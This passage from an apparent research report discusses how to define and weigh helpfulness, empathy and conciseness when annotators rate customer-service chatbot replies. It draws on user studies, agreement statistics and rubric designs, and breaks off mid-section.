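Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Most participants saw empathy as unnecessary or even disruptive when they wanted information, a solution or a finished piece of work. All 21 had used a chatbot for therapy or companionship, and the researchers recruited only people who had found a chatbot empathetic. A customer asking about opening hours probably wants no empathy in the answer if even these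 users want little of it when they ask for facts.

One participant wanted empathy and short answers at different times. After their father died, they asked a chatbot how to handle grief, and a reply without empathy would have upset them. But when they later needed a quick answer in the same chat, they didn't want the chatbot to keep sympathizing. For a shop, a customer's latest message may therefore be a better guide to tone than their first.

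The interviews also covered what happens after a chatbot fails at a task, which is the closest they come to a service complaint. A few participants felt that the chatbot was using sympathy to manage their reaction. One said it came across as "skipping over the issue" because it responded to their irritation and ignored the error that had caused it. The researchers use "a few" to mean fewer than a quarter of participants, so at most five people held this view. It is still a reason to be wary of reply B's opening, which puts four sentences of sympathy before the remedy. A parent who has lost two parcels may stop reading before then and conclude that the shop has nothing to offer.

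### What people say about length

There is less evidence on length. Suh and colleagues found no significant relationship between the length of a chatbot's replies and how empathetic users judged them to be. Average reply length across the four chatbots ranged from 651 to 1,827 characters. This counts against rewarding long replies on the assumption that more words convey more care.

The study provides less evidence about very short replies. Even reply B, at under 600 characters, is shorter than the average reply from the study's tersest chatbot. A customer could still notice the difference between one sentence of sympathy and none.

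The length of a response can also show whether the chatbot took the request into account. One participant in Suh and colleagues' study asked for a short introductory blurb and received a five-paragraph email. They asked the chatbot to compare the email with the request, received another five paragraphs, and gave up on what they called "a waste of my time". The participant considered this a failure of empathy, although they had only asked for a shorter answer.

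Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that encourages people to exercise. The first was instructed not to show empathy, the second had the ordinary warmth of its underlying model, and the third followed a scheme based on how health professionals respond to patients. In a pilot with 21 people, overly long responses were among the main complaints. The empathetic version generally wrote longer replies and averaged 3.89 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.38 for the version without empathy. With only nine and eight people in those two groups, the difference may be due to chance.

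The researchers tried to fix the problem before the main study, in which participants used all three versions in turn over six weeks. Some participants then complained that the regular check-ins were repetitive and too short, and wanted more detailed advice. When people give feedback like this, "too long" and "too short" are partly comments on content. People resent reading text that doesn't help them, and they want detail that does. A guideline that set only a word limit would deal with complaints that answers are too long, but could easily cause complaints that they are too short.

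The main study also suggests that asking people what they like may not be enough. Many participants interviewed afterwards hadn't noticed any difference in empathy between the versions, and average ratings of satisfaction and usefulness didn't differ significantly. But participants' intention to follow the advice rose about 0.08 points a week faster, on a five-point scale, with the empathetic version than with the one without empathy. Perhaps people benefit from warmth that they don't notice or ask for. However, the effect is tiny, and the main analysis covers only the 13 of 33 participants who remained in the study.

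### How far this applies to a shop

The studies by Suh, Cao, Li and their colleagues are not about customer service. Their participants wanted to talk to a chatbot, often about themselves, and its maker hadn't caused them a problem. A shop's customer usually wants to finish the conversation quickly. When the shop has caused the problem, its sympathy may be more necessary or less believable.

Some findings should still apply to shoppers. People in very different settings disliked sympathy that replaced an answer, and wanted less of it when their request was purely practical. There is little reason to expect shoppers to be more patient. The numbers are less likely to apply. Technology workers gave an extra 0.35 points for empathy, but that doesn't predict how a shop's customers will rate a reply. Advice about grief or a difficult boss is also a poor guide to how long a reply about a late delivery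 should be.

A shop with enough customers can fill some of the gaps itself. It can send replies with the same remedies but different amounts of sympathy to randomly chosen customers, then count how many had their problem solved without writing again. Detecting a small effect takes many conversations. If one style resolves 70% of complaints, the shop would need about 3,500 conversations for each style to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 73% at the usual 5% significance level. If it relied on ratings, and customers left them as rarely as they did on the fundraising platform, it would need about 18 times as many conversations to collect the same number of ratings.

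Until a shop has such results, its annotators should prefer the reply that does most to solve the problem. A short acknowledgement is reasonable when the customer has expressed feeling, but any further sympathy should not count in a reply's favour. This would put reply B's long opening at a disadvantage. These studies don't show how much reply A should be marked down for lacking a sentence of sympathy, since none of them compared one sentence with none.

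The evidence is uneven across the situations a guideline has to cover. A dash in the table means none of these studies tested that case.

| Situation | Empathy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Routine question | Little or none. Most of Cao and colleagues' participants didn't want it with practical requests. | Keep to what the customer asked for. This rests on individual comments to Suh and colleagues. |
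| Delay | – | – |
| Repeated failure | Address the failure itself. Sympathy without a fix felt manipulative to a few of Cao and colleagues' participants, and the best message may depend on how often the failure has happened. | – |
| Distress | Acknowledge the feeling briefly, then help. This rests on individual comments to Suh and colleagues. | Avoid long lists of suggestions, which overwhelmed one of Suh and colleagues' participants. |
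| Complaint that the company cannot grant | – | – |

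## Defining helpfulness, empathy and conciseness so that annotators can apply them

Usable definitions of "helpful", "empathetic" and "concise" name things an annotator could underline in a reply, such as a remedy, a false statement, a sentence about the customer's feelings or a sentence the customer doesn't need. An annotator who is asked to prefer the reply that does most to solve the customer's problem can't identify it from those three words alone.

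### What annotators judge consistently

The best evidence on empathy comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and several language models judged 200 conversations in which one person described a personal difficulty and another tried to support them. The judges answered questions about 21 components of empathic communication. The table gives the median weighted kappa among the three pairs of experts for six of these components.

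| What the experts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the supporter gave practical advice or help | 0.77 |
| Whether they tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| Whether they asked questions that encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 |
| Whether they used paraphrase to show understanding | 0.43 |
| Whether they validated the person's emotions | 0.39 |
| Whether they communicated an understanding of the person's experiences | 0.29 |

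Experts agreed well on questions and advice, which are easy to find in a transcript, but less well on validation and understanding, which required them to interpret what the supporter meant. They had little or no joint training, so a team that practised on shared examples could probably agree more often.

Crowd workers agreed much less with the experts (median kappa 0.33) than one of the language models did (0.60). They also gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 components. In one conversation, a supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through, but one crowd worker marked it as validation. A shop's annotators could disagree in the same way about "Parcels do go missing sometimes", so a guideline should include a few such sentences with the correct label.

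Experts may agree with each other but still judge replies differently from the people who receive them. On six components that support seekers had also rated, crowd workers matched the seekers' ratings better than experts did (median kappa 0.33 against 0.11). This may be only because crowd workers and seekers both rated generously, but the gap is another reason to consult customers when writing the rules.

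How a scale's levels are worded also matters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), models rated essays by learners of English from 1 to 5 on six traits. The levels for cohesion mention things a reader can find, such as transitional words, while the levels for grammar differ mainly in how many errors they allow ("throughout", "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no"). Four models matched the human label exactly on 35.8% to 44.6% of essays for cohesion, but on only 0.4% to 19.0% for grammar.

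Trained human raters gave the same score more often for grammar (50.4% of essays) than for cohesion (45.3%), possibly because their training had taught them how many errors count as "some" for a learner in grades 8 to 12, which the written scale doesn't specify. Nobody tested this by rewriting the grammar levels, and the two traits differ in other ways. Another model in the study did best on syntax, so not every model shows this pattern. Still, "some unnecessary words" is just as vague in a service guideline, because an annotator used to rambling chatbots will tolerate more of them.

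### Helpfulness in four parts

A weak definition of helpfulness might be:

> The reply is helpful and deals with the customer's problem.

An annotator could cite this in favour of reply A, B or C. A stronger definition asks four questions:

> 1. **Correctness:** Is every statement in the reply true, according to the order record and the policy?
> 2. **Coverage:** Does the reply answer everything the customer asked and offer every remedy the policy allows for this problem?
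> 3. **Next step:** Does the reply make clear what the customer should do now, or what the shop will do?
> 4. **Policy:** Does the reply keep to what the policy permits and include any notice it requires?

Replies A and B pass on all four. Reply C fails only on coverage, because it leaves out the refund. To see this, annotators need the policy and the order record on the same screen as the replies.

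The first two questions need to stay separate because people disagree about whether an omission is an error. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two sets of labels for the same chatbot replies. Disagreements about factual accuracy typically came from borderline cases in which an omission was counted as a factual gap in one set but not in the other. Under the definition above, reply C is fully correct and loses marks only for coverage.

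HelpSteer2, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used to study disagreement, combines completeness and accuracy in a single correctness scale. Its top level requires a reply to include all pertinent facts and contain no errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found a correlation of 0.94 between the correctness and overall helpfulness labels. With a correlation that high, a developer who has one rating learns very little from the other.

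Coverage is the easiest of the four to turn into levels, because annotators can count. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a five-level scale for completeness that runs from none of the necessary information, through less than half, about half and most, to all of it. On that scale, reply C gets a 3 because it includes one of the two remedies. But the middle level also covers cases where the right amount of information is unclear, so a 3 can mean either "half is missing" or "I don't know". A shop should avoid this flaw by giving annotators a separate option for when they don't know.

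A reply can look informative and still fail to give a useful next step. Rao and Callison-Burch built such failures into their test replies, including asking for details the user has already given, answering a related but different question, and adding so many qualifications that no usable advice remains. Lee and Han's assistant made the first mistake when it asked the Spotify customer for more information about the problem. "We are looking into this" is just as unhelpful if it gives no date and asks nothing of the customer.

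Annotators shouldn't expect a reply to include facts the assistant couldn't have known. None of the three replies gives an arrival date for the replacement, which a parent with a birthday coming up would want to know. If the order system had an estimated date, leaving it out is a failure of coverage. If it didn't, the assistant could only have given a date by making one up.

The policy question helps annotators catch replies that customers would love but that break policy. An offer of both a refund and a replacement would delight the parent, but the policy allows only one. Without the policy on screen, many annotators would label that reply the best.

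### Empathy that fits the customer

Customer-service training already has definitions of empathy. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating, Synthesizing, and Enhancing for Customer Support Conversation*, developed a framework from the guidelines of COPC, an international standard for managing customer service. It divides a conversation into five stages:

- **Connecting:** greeting the customer.
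- **Identifying:** understanding the problem.
- **Exploring:** looking for a solution.
- **Resolving:** carrying out the solution and confirming it.
- **Maintaining:** ending the conversation and preserving the relationship.

An agent can reorder the stages to suit the conversation. The framework also has twelve strategies, which describe what an agent does in a single turn: greeting, identity verification, emotional management, restatement, problem refinement, providing suggestions, information delivery, resolution implementation, feedback request, appreciation and closure, relationship continuation, and "others". Emotional management means to "express understanding and care for the customer's feelings to help alleviate negative emotions".

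That definition is useful for training staff because it explains what to do and why, but it is less useful for comparing replies. Annotators can see whether a reply expresses care, but not whether it alleviated anything. The definition also has no upper limit, so reply B satisfies it at least as well as reply C.

The researchers had a language model rewrite real Chinese service conversations to follow the framework. The 1,855 conversations that remained after review by COPC-certified experts form the CSConv dataset. The share of agent turns that used a named strategy rose from 55.28% to 97.82%. The average agent turn grew from 41.16 to 48.72 words, and the average number of agent turns per conversation rose from 9.63 to 13.91. Together, these averages imply that agents used about 678 words per conversation, up 71% from about 396.

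The framework may not explain all of that. Zhu and colleagues wanted examples for training staff, and chose DeepSeek-R1 for the rewriting because GPT-4o tended to write shorter, less emotional dialogues. They later rated replies on accuracy, helpfulness, understanding, coherence, informativeness and empathy, but not on length. A shop that borrowed these criteria would have none that discouraged extra words.

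Guidelines can define empathy by specific moves that an annotator can find in a reply. *DecoupledESC* (2025), which is about emotional support, lists two such moves. Restatement briefly rephrases what the person said, and reflection of feelings describes what they feel. In Reply C's first sentence, "this has happened twice" restates the complaint and "must be upsetting" describes the feeling.

The weak and strong definitions of empathy might then be:

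A weak definition of empathy is "The reply is warm and shows that we care." A stronger one is "The reply acknowledges the feeling the customer expressed, or the loss they described, in words that fit this case and are no more intense than the situation calls for. If the customer expressed no feeling and described no loss, mark 'does not apply'."

The phrase "or the loss they described" is there because many customers never name a feeling. When the parent mentions a child's birthday, an annotator can tell what the missing parcel has spoiled.

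The strong definition needs its last sentence because annotators won't all score a reply the same way when a criterion doesn't apply to it. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, one set of chatbot replies was judged on whether each reply made good use of a supplied fact, but for 18 replies there was no fact to use. The human label was "met" for all 18, while one model marked 16 of them "unmet". Without an instruction for such cases, some annotators would give a plain answer about opening hours the lowest score for empathy, and others would give it the highest.

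The guideline should also describe three ways in which an attempt at empathy can fail.

**Stock phrases** would fit any complaint. An annotator can test a sentence by imagining it in a reply about a broken kettle. "We take it very seriously" would fit there, but a sentence about the birthday wouldn't.

A phrase can also become stock through repetition, so annotators need to see the earlier turns. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* tracked ten kinds of supportive move, such as validation and advice, from one reply to the next. Models repeated a move in the next turn 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters in a different set of conversations. Users were less willing to return to conversations with more repetition, but the correlation was only −0.287 and doesn't show that repetition was the cause. A second "I understand how frustrating this is" should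 still earn no credit for empathy if the customer has expressed nothing new.

**Overreaction** means treating an inconvenience as a catastrophe. The occasion is a birthday, but Reply B says the parent shouldn't have to worry about a parcel "at a time like this", a phrase better suited to a bereavement. A customer who writes calmly about a late delivery of printer paper needs much less acknowledgement than the parent does.

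**Sympathy in place of action** acknowledges the customer's feeling but offers no help, as in "I completely understand your frustration and will pass it on." Participants in Suh and colleagues' study gave low empathy ratings to sympathetic replies that repeated an unhelpful answer, so capping such replies at level 3 for empathy is reasonable. They also lose marks for helpfulness, and the guideline should state that this double penalty is deliberate.

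### Conciseness as nothing left to cut

The conciseness instruction in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) is an example of what to avoid. It has the judge give 5 out of 5 to a response that delivers its message "without unnecessary verbosity", which only replaces one vague term with another. The judge also gets the response without the question it answers, so it has no basis for deciding which details the user needed.

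*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) offers a better starting point by defining an answer as concise if removing any words would harm its meaning or accuracy. To measure this, a language model produces three versions of the answer: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant sentences, and a copy with as many words deleted as possible while preserving the meaning. The less these versions shorten the answer, the more concise it was.

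With the best-performing models, this method agreed with people 94% of the time on which of two answers was more concise. A model that simply chose the more concise answer agreed with them only 39% of the time. The test was probably easy, because the researchers made the verbose answers by telling GPT-4o to add filler and repetition. A real reply such as B is harder to judge, since some people value the extra sentences.

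Annotators don't need software to apply the same idea. They can strike out whatever the customer wouldn't miss:

A reply is concise if removing any sentence or clause would cause the customer to lose information they need, a notice the policy requires, or a single fitting acknowledgement of their feelings. This is a stronger definition than "The reply is short and to the point."

Working with sentences and clauses saves annotators from arguing over single words. Regulatory disclosures are exempt from cutting because they can look redundant but still be necessary, as Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, point out. One acknowledgement is also exempt, so that a reply doesn't lose conciseness points for the sentence that earns it empathy points. Without this exemption, an annotator could strike out reply C's first sentence, because removing it wouldn't affect the parcel's delivery.

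By this test, replies A and C contain nothing to cut. An annotator could cut the third and fourth sentences of reply B, about how much birthdays matter and the parent's right to feel let down. Those sentences make up 46 of the reply's 109 words (42%), and without them it would still apologise, mention the birthday and offer both remedies.

A word count takes much less work, but it measures length rather than conciseness. Deleting "or a refund" from reply A would save three words but leave out one of the customer's options. A word limit would also penalise a customer who has three questions or needs step-by-step instructions for a return. A word count also wouldn't distinguish B, which ends with the remedies, from a reply of the same length that opens with them.

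Annotators may find it easier to judge how much text a response contains than how much of it is unnecessary. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, models matched the HelpSteer2 labels best on verbosity, which that dataset defines as the amount of detail relative to the request. Their weighted kappa was 0.58 to 0.69 on verbosity and at most 0.33 on three other qualities. But a detailed answer can contain nothing unnecessary, so if "concise" is defined as "contains little detail", a complete answer will score lower than one that leaves things out.

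Response length is harder to agree on than helpfulness. *Autorubric* used 100 labelled synthetic chatbot conversations, 50 of which were annotated a second time. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.777 for helpfulness, rated on a four-level scale, and 0.506 for response length, rated as "too brief", "too verbose" or "just right". The boundary between "just right" and "too brief" was a particular source of disagreement.

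These two figures don't show that helpfulness is easier to judge, because the helpfulness kappa gives partial credit for near misses and the length kappa doesn't. For example, on all 100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash had a higher kappa for helpfulness (0.625) than for length (0.552), even though it chose exactly the right helpfulness level only 38% of the time and the right length label 81% of the time. The first set of labels also came from the process that generated the conversations, so the 50-item check doesn't measure agreement between two people.

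Gemini identified only two of the 14 replies labelled too verbose, and rated 11 of the other 12 just right. A team that uses a model as its annotator should test it on padded replies before using it to judge length.

### Levels 1, 3 and 5

A team can now turn the strong definitions into a scale, using levels 2 and 4 for replies that fall between two descriptions. The one-third cutoff for conciseness is a starting point that the team should adjust after trying it on its own conversations.

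| Level | Helpfulness | Empathy | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The answer to all four questions is yes. **Replies A and B** offer both remedies and explain how to get them. | The reply acknowledges this customer's feeling or loss in proportion. **Reply C** mentions the repeated failure and the birthday in one sentence. | There is nothing to strike out. This applies to **replies A and C**. |
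| 3 | The reply is true, permitted and usable, but omits an answer or a remedy. **Reply C** leaves out the refund. | The reply acknowledges the feeling but uses stock phrases or overreacts. **Reply B** does both. | One sentence or clause could go. Reply A would drop to this level if it began "Thank you for contacting us today." |
| 1 | The reply misleads the customer, breaks the policy or gives them nothing to act on. "We are looking into this" is an example. | The reply ignores or dismisses a feeling or loss. **Reply A** doesn't acknowledge either. | A third or more of the words could go. **Reply B** could lose 42%. |

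The three replies are good training examples because each gets a different set of scores. An annotator who gives reply B a 5 for empathy is probably counting kind sentences, and one who gives reply C a 5 for helpfulness has missed the refund.

The levels add up to 13 for reply C, 11 for reply A and 9 for reply B. Reply C has the highest total even though it is the only one that omits a remedy, so the guidelines need separate rules for weighting the dimensions.

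### Double counting

Double counting happens when two criteria reward or penalise the same words. Suppose a guideline weights empathy, thoroughness and conciseness equally. An extra paragraph of apology might gain a point for empathy and another for thoroughness, because the reply looks fuller, but lose one for conciseness. The reply would score one point higher overall without telling the customer anything new.

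The criteria that Zhu and colleagues used allow annotators to count the same thing twice. A long apology that repeats the customer's complaint could earn credit for both understanding and empathy. The missing refund in reply C could lower both helpfulness and informativeness. Three professional annotators reached a kappa of 0.628 with these criteria, but annotators can agree and still double-count.

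Each feature of a reply should count toward only one dimension. A missing remedy counts against helpfulness, an unnecessary sentence against conciseness, and a sentence that doesn't suit the customer's situation against empathy. Thoroughness then doesn't need a separate score, because helpfulness already includes any part of it that helps the customer.

Reply B loses marks for both empathy and conciseness, apparently because of the same sentences. To judge the two separately, annotators can ask whether a sentence would still be a fault if it were the only sympathetic one in the reply. "At a time like this" would still be an overreaction, so it counts against empathy. "You have every right to feel let down" would be fine alone, so it counts only against conciseness.

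### The halo effect

Even when the qualities are defined separately, an annotator's overall impression of a reply can influence the rating of each one, as it may have done for Suh and colleagues' participants. This is called the halo effect. For example, an annotator who is irritated by reply B may overlook that it offers both remedies.

The halo effect can make agreement look better than it is. In the study of empathic communication, experts also estimated how much a reply would make its reader feel understood, validated, accepted, cared for and so on. They agreed fairly well, with a median kappa of 0.65 for "validated", even though transcripts don't show what a reader felt. But for eight of the nine ratings in that group, the other ratings predicted more than 90% of the variation. The experts may have agreed mainly on whether they liked the reply and let that opinion shape all nine ratings.

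Language models also show halo. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays, and measured halo as the correlation between a model's ratings of different qualities beyond what the essays' real quality explained. In an exploratory test, asking for each quality in a separate request cut halo roughly in half. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained human raters do.

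Human annotators can do something similar by rating a whole batch of replies for helpfulness, then for empathy, then for conciseness. This means reading every reply three times, so a team might do it only for a sample and compare the results with its ordinary ratings. If helpfulness and empathy scores are much less correlated in the sample, the ordinary ratings have a strong halo effect. It also helps to include replies that are good in one respect and bad in another, such as a kind reply that offers no remedy or a curt one that does. An annotator who gives the kind reply high marks on all three criteria is rating an overall impression instead of judging each criterion separately.

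## Writing rules for when the three conflict

A tradeoff rule tells annotators which reply to choose when no single reply is the most helpful, the most empathetic and the most concise. It can be a strict priority order, a gate, a weighted sum, a rule for one kind of situation, a tie-breaker, or permission to decide case by case and write down why. A guideline can combine several of these. With the same scores, any of the three replies can win, depending on the rule.

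Suppose an annotator scores the replies to the parent like this:

| | Helpfulness | Empathy | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reply B | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Reply C | 3 | 4 | 5 |

This annotator scored reply B more generously than the strict levels defined earlier, which give it 3 for empathy and 1 for conciseness. They scored reply C slightly lower for empathy than the 5 it gets under those levels. Annotators will sometimes differ this much even with good definitions, so it is worth checking whether a rule produces the same winner with both sets of scores.

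### Strict priority order

Under a strict priority order, annotators compare two replies on the most important dimension and look at the next one only if the replies tie. With helpfulness (h) first, empathy (e) second and conciseness (c) third, reply X beats reply Y if

h_X > h_Y, or h_X = h_Y and e_X > e_Y, or h_X = h_Y and e_X = e_Y and c_X > c_Y.

In a guideline, this becomes:

> Choose the more helpful reply. If both replies are equally helpful, choose the more empathetic one. If they are also equally empathetic, choose the more concise one.

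Reply C ranks last because it is less helpful than the other two. Replies A and B are equally helpful, so B ranks first because it is more empathetic. If conciseness came second, ahead of empathy, A would rank first.

Annotators can memorise this rule and apply it without arithmetic, and warmth can never make up for a missing remedy. But the rule also lets a trivial difference in helpfulness decide the result, so a cold, rambling reply scoring 5, 1 and 1 beats a kind, short one scoring 4, 5 and 5. The lower dimensions matter only when the higher ones tie exactly, which is common on a five-level scale and rare on a 100-point one. A team that moved to a finer scale would therefore make empathy less important without meaning to.

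OpenAI wrote an early priority rule for the contractors who evaluated InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022). In the final evaluations, they judged whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. The exception was when one output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as loans, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, the contractors gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or marked a tie if the task didn't make clear which was more likely to do so.

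The contractors had put helpfulness first, however, when they labelled the training data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and apply their training objectives, quotes this switch and finds no stated priority for GPT-4 or follow-up work. A shop that did the same would train its assistant by one standard and evaluate it by another.

The InstructGPT priority order would do little to help annotators choose between replies A and B. Under it, rambling is a failure of helpfulness and kindness is part of harmlessness, so a contractor who read it literally would put kindness above brevity and choose B. OpenAI probably didn't intend that, since reply A is curt but not unkind. For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That may help with a request for a poem, but with a shop's replies it leaves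 annotators to rely on their own tastes.

The exception can also produce contradictory labels. Suppose "slightly less truthful" means one level lower and "much more helpful" means at least two levels higher:

| | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Output P | 5 | 1 |
| Output Q | 4 | 3 |
| Output R | 3 | 5 |

Q beats P under the exception, and R beats Q in the same way. But R is two levels less truthful than P, so the exception doesn't apply and P beats R. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit this cycle, and a careful annotator produces it by following the instructions. A guideline writer who wants to soften a priority order with words like "slightly" should check it for cycles first.

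A strict order works better when there are no borderline differences to argue about. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority in the order root, system, developer, user and guideline, followed by material with no authority, such as quoted text. When instructions conflict, the higher level wins. Where an instruction comes from is usually a matter of fact, so it leaves less room for argument than a difference in empathy, which is a matter of degree. A shop can similarly rank its refund policy above its advice on tone.

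The 2025 document also ranks outputs. A high-quality answer, with or without an explanation after it, ranks first, followed by reasoning that leads to a high-quality answer. A low-quality answer ranks far below both. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The ideal response estimates about 100 and then gives the assumptions, and giving the assumptions first is a minor fault. An estimate of a million is a violation even with an explanation, and so is an estimate of 100 without one. Annotators need the example as well as the ranking, because the ranking alone doesn't show that this question needs an explanation.

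### Gates

A gate sets a minimum, and annotators compare only the replies that meet it. For the shop, a reply passes if its helpfulness score is at least 4 and, when the customer is upset, its empathy score is at least 3. Annotators then choose the shortest reply that passes.

> Set aside any reply that scores below 4 for helpfulness. If the customer has expressed a feeling or described a loss, also set aside any reply that scores below 3 for empathy. Choose the shortest reply that remains.

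For the parent, reply A fails on empathy and reply C fails on helpfulness, so reply B wins. Reply B also wins under the strict levels, where its 3 for empathy just meets the minimum. A calm customer might instead write, "Second order missing. What are my options?" The empathy gate then doesn't apply, and reply A beats a version of reply B that doesn't mention the birthday, because reply A is shorter.

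Reply B wins despite its 78 words of sympathy because it is the only reply that both offers the refund and acknowledges the birthday. The rule still favors short replies. Adding reply C's first sentence to the start of reply A would produce a reply of about 40 words that passes both gates and beats B. Under this rule, sympathy beyond the minimum never helps a reply, and the extra length can make it lose.

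OpenAI used something close to a gate in another InstructGPT task, in which contractors ranked continuations of a text that might be toxic. If all the continuations were plausible, contractors prioritized differences in toxicity over differences in plausibility.

Gates are least reliable when a score is near the threshold. If another annotator considers the refund a minor omission and gives reply C a 4 for helpfulness, C passes both gates and beats B on length, so a one-level change on one dimension reverses the result. Replacing the score with a question about the text fixes this. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), which is about persuasive claims in business documents, experts broke broad labels down into yes-or-no rules and marked "yes" only if the sentence explicitly stated the claim. For customer-service replies, "Does the reply offer both a replacement and a refund?" leaves an annotator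 less room for interpretation than "Is helpfulness at least 4?"

The guideline also has to cover pairs in which neither reply passes. In the parent's case, an annotator who sees only A and C must choose between A, which fails the empathy gate, and C, which fails the helpfulness gate. The simplest solution is to rank the gates, so that failing on helpfulness is worse than failing on empathy. Then A beats C, and B beats both. The preferences can't form a cycle, because each reply's rank depends only on its own features.

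The rule "Choose the shortest" also needs care, because word count measures length, not conciseness. Annotators should compare how much unnecessary text each reply contains and use word count only to break ties.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum turns the three scores into one total:

S = w_h × h + w_e × e + w_c × c, where the three weights add up to 1.

> Multiply the helpfulness score by 0.5 and the empathy and conciseness scores by 0.25 each. Add the results and choose the reply with the higher total.

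| Weights (helpfulness / empathy / conciseness) | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 3.75 | B |
| 0.5 / 0.15 / 0.35 | 4.4 | 3.95 | 3.85 | A |
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | C |

Each set of weights gives a different reply the top score, though all three sets might look reasonable. Shifting 0.1 from empathy to conciseness, as between the first two rows, is enough to change the winner. With the weights in the last row, annotators would teach the assistant to leave out the refund.

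Weighted sums have advantages. A large difference counts for more than a small one, every dimension always matters, and the totals can't rank responses in a cycle. A team can also change the balance between dimensions without rewriting the guideline. But the method gives a rise in empathy from 1 to 2 the same value as a rise from 4 to 5, although the parent would surely notice the first more, since it is the move from coldness to basic courtesy.

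It also lets a reply make up for a serious fault with small strengths. Giving helpfulness a large weight may not prevent this, because the weight needed depends on scores the team hasn't seen yet. With the scores above, reply C can win only if helpfulness weighs less than 9/23, or about 0.39, so a weight of 0.5 is enough to stop it. With the strict levels, where B scores 5, 3 and 1 and C scores 3, 5 and 5, the limit rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. At weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, replies A and C then tie at 4.0 and B drops to 3.5.

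The more helpful reply is certain to win only if helpfulness has a very high weight, w_h. On a five-level scale, a less helpful reply can lead by at most four levels on empathy and four on conciseness, which together are worth 4 × (1 − w_h). A one-level lead on helpfulness is worth w_h, so it always wins only if w_h > 4 × (1 − w_h), or w_h > 0.8. Above 0.8, the weighted sum acts as a priority order with helpfulness first, and the team might as well write it as one.

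### Hidden weights in ByteDance's rubrics

A rubric weights a longer list of criteria, and overlapping criteria can change the balance without anyone noticing. Gao and colleagues published three rubrics used to train OlaMind, the ByteDance assistant they developed. A language model wrote each rubric for a single customer question, using the service policy and several sample replies. It could give a good feature a weight of 1 to 5 and a fault −1 or −2.

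In one example, a customer asks how many accounts they can verify with a single ID card. The answer is one. The rubric has seven items with positive weights, which add up to 24:

| What the items reward | Items and their weights | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Conciseness 4, no irrelevant information 3, no extra expansion 3 | 10 | 42% |
| A correct, full answer | Accuracy 5, completeness 4 | 9 | 38% |
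| Tone | Friendliness 3, appropriate form of address 2 | 5 | 21% |

The three brevity items cover nearly the same thing and together have twice the weight of accuracy, the highest-weighted single item. One sample reply gives the right answer and then mentions that businesses can create sub-accounts. That sentence violates two of the brevity items and arguably the third, so the reply would lose 10 points. It would lose at most 9 for leaving out part of the answer, even if the annotator deducted points under both accuracy and completeness.

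These totals make the system look more precise than it is, because the judge model doesn't add up the points. It is instructed to treat the weights as signs of importance and give one overall score from 1 to 5. The overlap may therefore have had less effect in OlaMind's training than it would have with annotators who add up the points. A shop that borrows the format should merge the three items. If brevity then keeps a weight of 4, it has 22% of the positive points, compared with 28% for tone and 50% for a correct, full answer.

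Read literally, the negative items penalise good replies. "No tone violations" has a weight of −1, and its description asks for a reply without preaching, sarcasm or insults, so a polite reply loses a point. "Format compliance", at −2, has the same flaw. Annotators will probably guess what the writer meant, but naming a penalised item after the fault, such as "contains sarcasm or insults", is safer.

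In the second example, a customer asks, "Can you help unban my account?" The policy allows the assistant only to ask which penalty record the customer means. Moderate empathy that doesn't promise too much earns 3 of the 32 positive points, and a reply loses 1 point if it overreacts to negative feelings that the customer hasn't shown. Rewarding a little empathy and penalising too much is a sensible way to define a middle, but here the penalty is smaller than the reward. The customer has expressed no feeling, yet one sample reply begins "Dear, don't worry". If an annotator counted that as both empathy and overreaction, the reply would still gain 2 points.

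The third rubric avoids this by giving 4 points for a three-step response (acknowledgement, "responsibility expression" and practical guidance) only when users express concerns. "Responsibility expression" needs a definition, because OLABENCH treats admitting that the platform is at fault as a business risk. The rubric's writer presumably wanted "I'll look after this for you" rather than "This was our fault."

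That rubric also shows why a promise beyond policy needs a gate. It deducts 2 points for an absolute promise and adds 3 for an affectionate form of address such as "Dear". If an annotator added up the points, a reply that guaranteed something the company can't deliver could more than make up the loss by including "Dear". Gao and colleagues' separate policy judge gives the minimum score to replies that cross a red line, but the training adds that score to other rewards, so this isn't a full gate either.

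### Rules for particular situations

Under a conditional rule, the quality that comes first depends on the customer's situation. The priority can then be different for an upset customer than for someone who wants the opening hours, as the evidence on unwelcome sympathy suggests it should be.

The condition has to be as clear as the rule itself. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* has a useful template, which describes each annotation rule by its intent, its decision boundary (what makes one case X and another Y) and the circumstances in which it applies. For the shop, a rule in this form could be:

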